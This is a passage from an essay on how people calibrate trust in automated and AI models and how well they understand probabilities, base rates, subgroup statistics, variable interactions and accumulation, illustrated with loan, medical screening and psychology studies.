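Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", because both too much and too little can cause problems. They mention pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

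Calibrated trust rises and falls with the model's reliability. Suppose the bank's model recommends approving or rejecting each of 100 applicants, and is right about 80 of them. One loan officer follows every recommendation, including the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance is 20 out of 20. A more selective officer follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

There are only two options, so an officer who overrules the model is right exactly when the model is wrong. The table adds two officers who follow the model just as often as the selective officer does.

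| Loan officer | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Total followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Selective | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |
| Follows three in four, whatever their quality | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 |
| Overrules only right recommendations | 55 | 20 | 75 | 55 |

Three of the officers follow the model 75 times, and all three might say that they trust it about 75%. A researcher who recorded only that average would think they were equally good at using the model, when one makes 85 right decisions and another makes 55. If an officer follows T recommendations, of which W are wrong, then

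right decisions = T + 20 − 2W

The average reveals T but not W.

Matching how often people rely on a model to its accuracy doesn't help. If a model is right 80% of the time and an officer follows a random 80% of its recommendations, she can expect 68 right decisions out of 100, 64 from following it and 4 from overruling it. That is 12 fewer than if she had always followed it. So for someone who can't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, always following it is a sensible policy, even though it maximizes overreliance.

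To do better, she needs to know something about individual cases. Lee and See use "specificity" for trust in particular functions or at particular moments, and "calibration" for the match between trust and what the machine can do. If the officer follows a random 80%, her trust is calibrated on average but has no specificity.

An explanation could be most useful for helping users judge when to rely on a model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it is more reliable for some groups of people than for others. The model is no more accurate, but the user now has some idea of when to follow it.

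### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can't observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they often ask people about it. One widely used questionnaire has 12 items, and a person's trust score is the total or average of their answers. Some studies ask a single question instead, which is quicker but usually less reliable, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*.

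Other researchers watch what people do. They may count how often people follow the model or, if the output is a number, calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a buyer values an apartment at $1 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $1.15 million, the buyer has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.75.

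Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that questionnaires measure trust while behaviour measures reliance, and that confusing trust with reliance may be one reason why studies of transparency have conflicting results. They compare two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the model. Heatmaps and example-based explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions. This improved their understanding, but their trust, as measured by a questionnaire, didn't change. The results seem to conflict because both teams said they were studying trust, but explanations may affect what people do more than the trust they report. The tasks also differed, so the choice of measure may not fully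 explain the different results.

Scharowski and colleagues cite another experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Lee and See describe a study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated ones. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. The loan officer who is under orders would score perfectly on reliance despite her distrust, which only a questionnaire, preferably an anonymous one, would reveal.

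Jacovi and colleagues add that a study can't measure trust unless the participants depend on the model and have something to lose. If participants already know the answer, asking whether they trust the model measures something else. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven collections of text that researchers commonly use to develop explainable language models, and only two or three involved both enough effort and a serious enough risk to make trust a meaningful question.

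A high score on either kind of measure could still reflect unwarranted trust. To test for this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The loan officer who has never checked the model would probably give the same answers both times.

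## What people can grasp about probability

People can match their trust to a model's reliability only if they have some idea of how reliable it is. They usually get this information as a number. A weather service announces a 30% chance of rain, a picture classifier labels an image "cat" with a probability of 0.93, and a hospital tells patients that its scan-reading model is right 90% of the time. According to Premise 2, people who see a model's workings can understand them. A probability is a good first test of this premise because it is far simpler than a list of weights.

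### What a positive result means

Psychologists often use a problem about breast cancer screening. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, give these facts about women aged 40 who take part in routine screening:

- The probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%. This is the base rate, meaning how common the illness is before anyone looks at her test.
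- If she has cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%.
- If she doesn't have cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%.

A woman has a positive mammogram. How likely is it that she has cancer?

Bayes' theorem gives the answer. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate of 80% and f the false alarm rate of 9.6%, then

chance of cancer after a positive test = b × d / [ b × d + (1 − b) × f ]

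The top line is the chance that a woman has cancer and also tests positive. The bottom line is the chance that she tests positive for any reason. With the numbers filled in,

chance of cancer after a positive test = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

So she has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most people guess much higher. In a 1982 report that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%.

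The answer is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary women:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 (7.8%) have cancer. The test finds most cancers, but healthy women outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so most positive results come from healthy women even though only a fairly small share of them test positive.

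The same test means something very different in a group where cancer is more or less common:

| Women with cancer, per 1,000 | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result means cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 96 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 95 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 86 | 48% |
| 300 | 240 | 67 | 78% |

The physicians' estimates would have been right if between a fifth and a third of the women had cancer. The same problem arises when a model looks for fraud among millions of honest payments, where the base rate is usually much lower.

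### Percentages and counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed people's errors to the use of percentages. They argued that for most of history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a new disease. Eight of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When another patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease, which is 8 in 103. She can ignore the base rate because her counts already reflect it (the 8 is small because the disease is rare). If she had only the percentage of each group with the symptom, she would have to multiply by the base rate herself.

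To test the idea, they gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student attempted every problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted only if it was right to within rounding and the notes showed a valid method. The students solved 16% of the problems when they were given ordinary percentages and 46% when they were given counts. A shorter version, which supplied the two figures for the final division, raised these rates to 28% and 50%.

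The notes also showed how students went wrong. The most common mistake was to find the chance of both having the illness and testing positive, 0.8% in the mammogram problem, and stop there. Some students gave the detection rate, 80%, as their answer. Others subtracted the false alarm rate from it, which gives 70.4%. These two answers are close to the ends of the physicians' range, so many of the physicians may have done the same.

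Counts help when they all come from the same 1,000 women, because the reader can see which group is part of which. Percentages that describe groups, such as "80% of women with breast cancer test positive", still leave the reader to multiply. In a second experiment, 15 students at the University of Konstanz used a correct method in 60 of 540 attempts with percentages of groups, and in 66 of 540 with probabilities for one person.

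Later studies confirmed the benefit but found lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, described an early version of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, with 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give the averages from the final version:

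| | Text only | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 4% correct | 26% correct |
| Counts | 24% correct | 47% correct |

People are about six times as likely to succeed with counts as with percentages, but three quarters still fail. Adding a diagram to percentages helps about as much as switching to counts. This supports psychologists who think counts work mainly by making the groups and subgroups visible, rather than because evolution gave people a special ability to reason with them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have replied that clear groups and easier arithmetic were part of their theory from the start. The dispute matters little for designing a hospital leaflet, since both sides would recommend counts and a picture.

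Some reported gains from using counts may be too large. Pighin (2016) objected that one experiment's marking scheme accepted common mistakes, such as dividing the true positives by the whole population instead of by everyone who tested positive. Counts also don't suit every question. Fenwick and colleagues summarise experiments in *How general is the natural frequency effect* (2024) in which percentages often worked better when people had to say how likely it was that a woman both had cancer and tested positive. Several of the percentage displays already contained the answer, while people using counts had to find two numbers and combine them.

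### When a longer story seems more likely

Some mistakes about probability involve no arithmetic at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose the more probable statement:

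1. Linda is a bank teller.
2. Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. They found that 85% chose feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how closely Linda resembled each description, and that she seemed more like a feminist bank teller. When they left out her personality and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

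They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice:

| Who answered | Question | Share who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Which is more probable? | 85% |
| Students | Same, with statement 1 ending "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Students | Which would you bet on, to win $10? | 56% |
| Graduate students with several statistics courses | How probable is each? | 36% |

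Expertise in the subject didn't prevent errors either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by how likely they were. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across problems of this kind, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone, although a pair of symptoms can't be more likely than either one of them. Of the 62 physicians who were asked, 60 said they hadn't taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and nothing else, a reading that would have excused their ranking.

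A more general defence is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, so people may have sensibly answered a different question. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by describing a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offering $25 if a chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so whenever it turned up, the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. The question didn't use the word "probable", so the word's ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

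The format of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman found the mistake much less common when they asked how many people in a group fitted each description. When they asked for percentages, 65% of 147 students still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack.

The experiment on forecasters is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to build trust with explanations. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. Adding a cause more than tripled the average estimate, although the extra condition could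 only make the prediction less likely to come true. A bank might similarly tell an applicant that she will probably lose her job and then default. Many people would presumably find this more convincing than a prediction of default alone, even though it is narrower.

### Thirty per cent of what?

A single probability can confuse people even when they have nothing to calculate. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning. People in all four European cities judged it the least appropriate option. Their favourite was that it will rain for 30% of the time, and their second choice was that it will rain over 30% of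 the area.

Being used to such forecasts doesn't always prevent people from misunderstanding them. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn said that many people make the same two mistakes about a 20% chance of rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues trace misunderstandings of probabilities to a missing reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. Model outputs usually omit it too. If a bank tells an applicant that she has a 12% risk of default, she may think she will miss 12% of her payments. The bank means that 12 of every 100 applicants with her score fail to repay, and it could easily say so.

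### Where people judge well

In other experiments people do much better. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) asked people to make predictions from a single fact, such as a film's final earnings from what it had earned so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. The typical answers were close to what Bayes' theorem gives when it starts from real data about films and lifespans. People seemed to know roughly how such things vary and to combine this with the new fact, the same kind of reasoning they get wrong in the mammogram problem. They did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, a subject few people have much experience with.

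These typical answers were medians, though, and a median can be accurate even when many of the individual answers are not. That matters for a loan applicant, who has to judge alone.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2021 review by Lejarraga and Hertwig, *How experimental methods shaped views on human competence and rationality*, in which experience also matters. According to the summary, people who learn the odds by repeatedly sampling cases, as the physician without books would have, make inferences and decisions close to what probability theory recommends, while people who only read a description of the odds do not.

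So someone who uses a model every day might develop a good sense of how far to rely on it, even if she can't solve the mammogram problem on paper. But she would have to find out which of its answers were right, and in most experiments on people working with AI, the participants don't get this feedback. She would also need many cases. If 1% of women have cancer, a doctor who screens 50 of them has a 60% chance of seeing no cases. An applicant who deals with the bank once learns almost nothing this way and has to depend on the description.

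### Reading a model's accuracy and confidence

A description of a model often begins with its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Suppose a hospital's model has the same detection and false alarm rates as the mammogram. Out of 1,000 women, it correctly identifies 8 who have cancer and 895 who don't, so the hospital can truthfully call it 90% accurate. A woman with a positive result may well conclude that she has a 90% chance of having cancer, when the true figure is 7.8%. High accuracy doesn't even show that a model can detect cancer, since only 10 of the 1,000 women have it and a program that labelled them all healthy would be 99% accurate.

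People's trust in a model depends on the accuracy they observe as well as the accuracy they are told. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran large experiments in which ordinary people made predictions with a model's help. Participants were told how accurate the model had been on test data and also saw how often it was right in practice. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, report that both figures affected trust, measured either by questionnaire or by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy participants observed, and they were more likely to gain trust in the model if it did better than they did. It is sensible to weigh a stated accuracy against results in this way, but people can do so only if they get to see the results.

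Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also describe a 2019 study by Kocielnik and colleagues, who found that stating a system's accuracy in advance was one of several ways to make people's expectations more realistic. It could also make people more willing to accept an imperfect system, depending on the kind of errors the system made.

Accuracy describes a model's performance over many cases. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to one answer, like the 0.93 for the cat. It is well calibrated if about 93% of the pictures that get 0.93 are cats, and likewise for other values. Well-calibrated confidence figures could spare people most of the trouble with base rates. A calibrated screening model would give the woman's probability of cancer as 7.8%, and neither she nor her doctor would need Bayes' theorem. But that figure depends on the base rate in the population for which the developers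 calibrated the model. If the hospital moved the model to a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 women have cancer, it would still output 7.8% for a positive result, although the probability of cancer would now be 78%. A doctor would need to understand base rates to see why the figure was wrong.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people make good use of a model's confidence scores. Participants who saw the model's confidence in each prediction appropriately relied on it more when the confidence was high, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the person can do better than the model on that case, and often the participants couldn't.

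Chatbots usually answer in words, without giving a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probability a language model internally assigned to its answer with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations thought it was right more often than it was, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers made the wording reflect the model's internal uncertainty, people overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Much of the failure therefore came from the model's usual wording, which left out useful information about its uncertainty. Newer models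 are right more often, which should reduce the overestimate, but that doesn't give readers a reason to treat length as evidence of accuracy.

### What remains when the format is good

The average success rate of 24% with counts is puzzling, because the last step is only to add two numbers and compare one of them with the total. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examines what people write down. The 180 participants were university students, most of them training to teach mathematics. In one problem, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others. So 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

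In a study by Weber and colleagues, students turned 49% of the problems with counts into percentages before solving them. On the heroin problem, those who kept the counts were right 61% of the time, compared with 9% for those who converted them. Students translated only 18% of the percentage problems into counts, although doing so raised success on the heroin problem from 13% to 53%. Weber and colleagues blame school, where students practise percentages for years and may come to think that counts aren't proper mathematics.

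The students chose their own methods, but a preference for counts among the better students doesn't seem to explain the result. The 42 students on the most demanding mathematics course solved 50% of the problems and the rest solved 21%, but both groups used counts about equally often.

Even so, 39% of the students who kept the counts got the heroin problem wrong, despite having a calculator, a tree diagram and no time limit. People with less mathematics do worse. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. The 2015 review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites an experiment by Ayal and Beyth-Marom in which success rates dropped sharply when a problem needed more than one operation, even if each operation was very simple.

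Teaching helps a good deal. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study of medical students who took a one-hour class. Almost none could solve such problems beforehand. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to translate percentages into counts could do so, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that training of this kind raised the share of correct answers among 160 gynaecologists from 21% to 87%. Such training is practical for a hospital's doctors, but hardly for everyone who wants a loan from a bank.

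The way probabilities are presented probably causes much of the confusion about chances of rain, part of the trouble with base rates and a good part of people's overconfidence in chatbots. Better presentation helps less when people have to combine several figures, or when they are drawn to a detailed story, which still misled a third of the graduate students who had studied statistics. The safest course is to combine the figures for them. For example, a hospital could tell a woman with a positive result that 8 of every 103 women in her position have cancer. Premise 2 is believable for a statement like that, but it is already doubtful for the three percentages in the original problem. A model's workings nearly always involve more than three numbers.

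## What people can grasp about groups with many differing or interacting members

The members of a group usually differ in ways that a figure such as 8 in 103 leaves out. A bank's applicants, for example, differ in age, income and debt. The bank's model may be much more accurate for some of them than for others, and the effect of one fact about an applicant may depend on the rest. To understand how the model treats people, someone has to summarise groups, notice the differences within them and work out how several facts combine. Psychologists have studied all three tasks, mostly without using models, and the tasks seem to get harder for people in roughly that order.

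### Averages and shares

People can judge the average of a group at a glance while learning little about any one member. Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, briefly showed people a set of circles of different sizes. They were good at judging whether another circle was larger or smaller than the average, but poor at saying whether a particular circle had been in the set. Later researchers found a similar ability with other things, including the average expression of a set of faces, and call it ensemble perception.

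People find shares harder to judge, at least when they have to estimate them from general knowledge. The polling company YouGov asked Americans to estimate the size of 43 groups. On average, they guessed that 21% of adults were transgender, when the true figure was 0.6%. People usually guess too low for large groups, such as Christians in the United States.

Many researchers and journalists blame fear of minorities or media coverage. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, offer a duller explanation. They think that people compare a group with everyone outside it, and that they do so on a logarithmic scale. A share p then becomes its log-odds:

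r = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

On this scale, 20% is about as far from 6% as it is from 50%. People who are unsure also pull their estimate towards a prior, meaning the share they would expect of a typical group:

log-odds of the answer = γ × r + (1 − γ) × r₀

Here r₀ is the log-odds of the prior, and γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people put on what they know about this particular group. Pulling an uncertain estimate towards a typical value is sensible because it reduces the average error, but it also makes small groups seem too large and large groups too small.

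Suppose that the prior is 50%, which has log-odds of 0, and that people know the true share but give it a weight of only 0.25. For transgender Americans,

r = ln(0.006 / 0.994) = −5.11

log-odds of the answer = 0.25 × (−5.11) = −1.28

which converts back to a share of 22%. The same weight also comes close to YouGov's averages for two other groups:

| Group | True share | Predicted answer | Average answer |
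|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 31% | 29% |

Three groups prove little, since someone who answered "about a quarter" every time would do nearly as well. Landy and colleagues had much more data. In a survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries, the average answers were typically off by 17 percentage points, but by only 6 after the researchers allowed for this kind of rescaling. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet most of those estimates were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size, which makes fear of immigrants a less likely explanation for the overestimates.

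*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Its formula explained the estimates far better than attitudes to particular groups did. Americans made the same errors about how many of their fellow citizens have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

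Rescaling probably doesn't fully explain why people overestimate the size of minorities. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, point to experiments in which 45% of the faces were Black and people's average estimate was above 50%. Pulling an estimate towards a prior of 50% or less can't raise it from 45% to above 50%. They argue that members of a minority stand out and are easier to remember. Researchers disagree about whether the group's social position adds to the overestimation. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, point out that people also overestimate the number of blue marbles among a majority of red ones.

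### Precise averages and unpredictable individuals

Even someone who knows the right average may misjudge how much the members vary. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) describes an experiment in which 2,351 people recruited online imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and participants had to say how much they would pay to rent a special one that averages 104 metres.

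With either boulder, individual slides vary a lot. Their standard deviation, σ, is 15.3 metres, so about 95% of slides fall within 30 metres of the average. The average itself is much less uncertain. After n slides, its standard error is

σ / √n = 15.3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.48 metres

so 1,000 slides are enough to locate the average to within about a metre. A graph of the two averages with these narrow margins has a clear gap between the boulders. A graph of the range of individual slides has two long bars that almost completely overlap. Both are accurate, and both come from the same data.

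The special boulder would win about 57% of the time against a standard one, compared with 50% for another standard boulder. The extra 7 points are worth about 18 Ice Dollars to someone who doesn't mind risk. People who saw the narrow margins offered more than people who saw the wide ranges and overestimated their chance of winning by more. In a second experiment, drawing the narrow margins on a wider axis reduced the error, but less than showing the range of slides or an animation of one random slide after another.

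Experts can also greatly overestimate the effect of a treatment when they see only how precisely an average is known. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) found this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, which reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants answered more accurately when graphs also showed how much individual outcomes varied. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, compared eight kinds of graph and found that marking the averages slightly biased people's judgments.

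If 16,000 past borrowers had a certain credit score and 12% of them defaulted, a bank knows the default rate for that score to within about half a percentage point. But it can't tell which of the next 100 borrowers with that score will default. An applicant who hears that the bank has measured her risk very precisely may think it knows more about her than it does.

People also underestimate how much others differ from them. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* describes a study of how people understand the names of animals and politicians. Participants tended to expect about two thirds of the others to agree with their answers, even on questions where almost nobody did. They expected more agreement only when actual agreement was very high. If this extends to explanations, a developer who finds an explanation of a model clear will probably expect most users to find it clear too.

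### When a total reverses its parts

Sometimes an overall figure points the opposite way from the figure for every subgroup. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The usual example comes from a comparison of kidney stone treatments that Charig and colleagues published in 1986:

| | Treatment A succeeded | Treatment B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
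| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and better on large ones, yet B did better overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of A's cases but only 23% of B's. Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the number of patients:

A = (87/350) × 93% + (263/350) × 73% = 78%

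B = (270/350) × 87% + (80/350) × 69% = 83%

For a fair comparison, both treatments need the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, A's success rate would be 83% and B's 78%, the reverse of the unadjusted figures.

A is therefore the better choice for a patient who cares only about success, whatever the size of the stone. Splitting the data by stone size helps because stone size came before the treatment and influenced which one the doctors chose. Splitting by something the treatment changes can mislead. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, and a researcher splits patients by their blood pressure after taking it, the comparison within each subgroup leaves out the drug's benefit. The two studies could produce identical tables, so a reader has to know what caused what before deciding whether to rely on the combined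 results or the subgroup results.

Nobody could spot the reversal from the bottom row alone, however good they were at statistics. It becomes visible only if someone has recorded the stone sizes and thinks to split the patients by them.

### How many variables people can combine

In the both-or-nothing loan model, low debt added 10 points for an applicant with a high income and nothing for anyone else. This is an interaction between two variables, and its size is a difference between two effects:

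effect of low debt at high income − effect of low debt at low income = 10 − 0 = 10

Suppose this figure is 10 for employees but 2 for the self-employed. The difference of 8 is an interaction among three variables. A fourth variable would require comparing two such differences, and so on. If every variable has two values, the number of cases to compare doubles with each added variable, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five.

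Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. They chose these problems because they are hard to break into smaller ones, so people have to consider all the variables together. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most people can process.

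People's confidence fell along with their performance, according to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), so they had some idea that they were struggling. In the same announcement, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision because the simplified version leaves something out. For example, a loan officer might remember that the model favors applicants with high incomes but forget that it does so only when their debts are low.

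The limit applies to combining variables all at once. People can work through many problems one step at a time, which is why Rudin's rule list for predicting arrests is easy to use. A clerk can easily follow a decision tree with six yes-or-no questions for one applicant, even if the tree contains an interaction among six variables. Understanding how the six answers combine for everyone means comparing up to 64 paths. So a model can pass Lipton's test of simulatability, which requires that a person can work through each prediction, even if nobody has a good grasp of how the model treats people in general.

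### Groups that change over time

Some problems are hard even with two variables. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph with two lines, showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute. More people entered than left until the lines crossed at minute 13, and after that more left than entered. The store was therefore fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because the net loss after minute 13 was clearly larger than the net gain before it.

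| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 31% |

All the students had taken calculus, and most had a degree in science, engineering or mathematics. The most common wrong answer for the fullest moment was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Students who chose it seem to have assumed that a total rises and falls in step with the flow into it. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic.

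Further experiments ruled out several explanations for the errors. The students did no better with a similar graph covering only 12 minutes. Bar charts may have helped slightly, but tables and written descriptions did not. Undergraduates struggled just as much when the graph was about water in a bathtub. Another group of 32 students could leave up to an hour early if they got everything right. Five of them correctly identified the fullest moment at the first attempt. The other 27 tried again after learning that they were wrong, and 4 got it right.

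In the easiest version of the task, ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. When 37 undergraduates were asked how many people were in the store after each of the first five minutes, 18 got it wrong. Most of those 18 wrote 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

The same mistake could easily affect how people judge a model's record. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 500 people one year, 400 the next and 300 the year after. A chart of its yearly errors slopes down, but the total number of people it has wrongly rejected has grown from 500 to 1,200.

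### Looking for a leader

When people see an orderly pattern in a group, they also tend to assume that a leader arranged it or a single event started it. Mitchel Resnick, who designs programming tools for children, called this the centralized mindset in his 1994 book *Turtles, Termites, and Traffic Jams*. In one of his examples, two high-school students simulated cars on a road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up. The students added a police radar trap to cause a jam, and expected traffic to flow smoothly once they removed it. Jams still formed, and they drifted backwards while the cars drove forwards.

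Scientists have had the same habit. Resnick recounts that biologists long assumed special founder cells made slime mould cells gather into a cluster, although ordinary cells can do this by responding to chemicals from their neighbours. His evidence consists mostly of stories and observations of a few students, so we can't infer much from it about how common the habit is. But a rejected loan applicant might ask which fact about her "decided" the outcome, when the model combined them all and would have approved her if any of several had been different.

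### Training, words and simulation

Some of these failures can be avoided. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen argue that people's difficulty with accumulation comes largely from graphs and numbers. When they gave people three problems entirely in words, such as what to do with the tap to keep the water level steady in a leaking bath, an average of 86% of answers were correct. Accuracy ranged from 98% for the bath to 70% for a question about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which included percentages and some technical detail.

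They also tried small changes to the usual tasks. When people had to graph the numbers entering and leaving, 16% succeeded with the standard version and 40% with one that gave more information, including how many people were there at the start. Some knew that arrivals had to equal departures to keep the number of children on a playground constant, but drew two parallel lines instead of two identical ones.

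It is encouraging that most people understand that a bath fills when more water comes in than goes out, but a bath is about the most familiar example possible. Fischer and Degen accept that people have severe difficulties if understanding means using quantitative data to work out what happens, and reports on models consist mainly of such data.

Training also helps people understand accumulation. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman tested MIT graduate students and found that an introductory course greatly improved their answers, although a minority still used the correlation heuristic. A bank could send its staff on such a course, but it could not send its applicants.

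Simulation is more promising for the public, since people can watch it without training. The animated boulders in experiments by Hofman and colleagues are good evidence that simulation can help people see variation. Resnick's students learned about traffic jams by running their own program and seeing their prediction fail. An interactive version of a loan model might work similarly, by letting an applicant change her income or debt and see the new score. She would learn how the model behaves near her own case, though a few tries would show her only a tiny part of the model's behavior.

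### Reading a model's results by subgroup

A model's overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a model is right about 60% of a group that makes up one applicant in twenty, and about 97% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is about 95%. A table with a row for each group makes the gap easy to see because, unlike an interaction among five variables, it requires the reader to compare only two numbers at a time.

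The table should also give the size of each group, since readers who have to guess will probably overestimate the size of small groups. A description of who was in the test should accompany it. If two hospitals test different models and the better model is tested on mostly difficult cases, it may have the lower overall accuracy, just as treatment A did worse overall.

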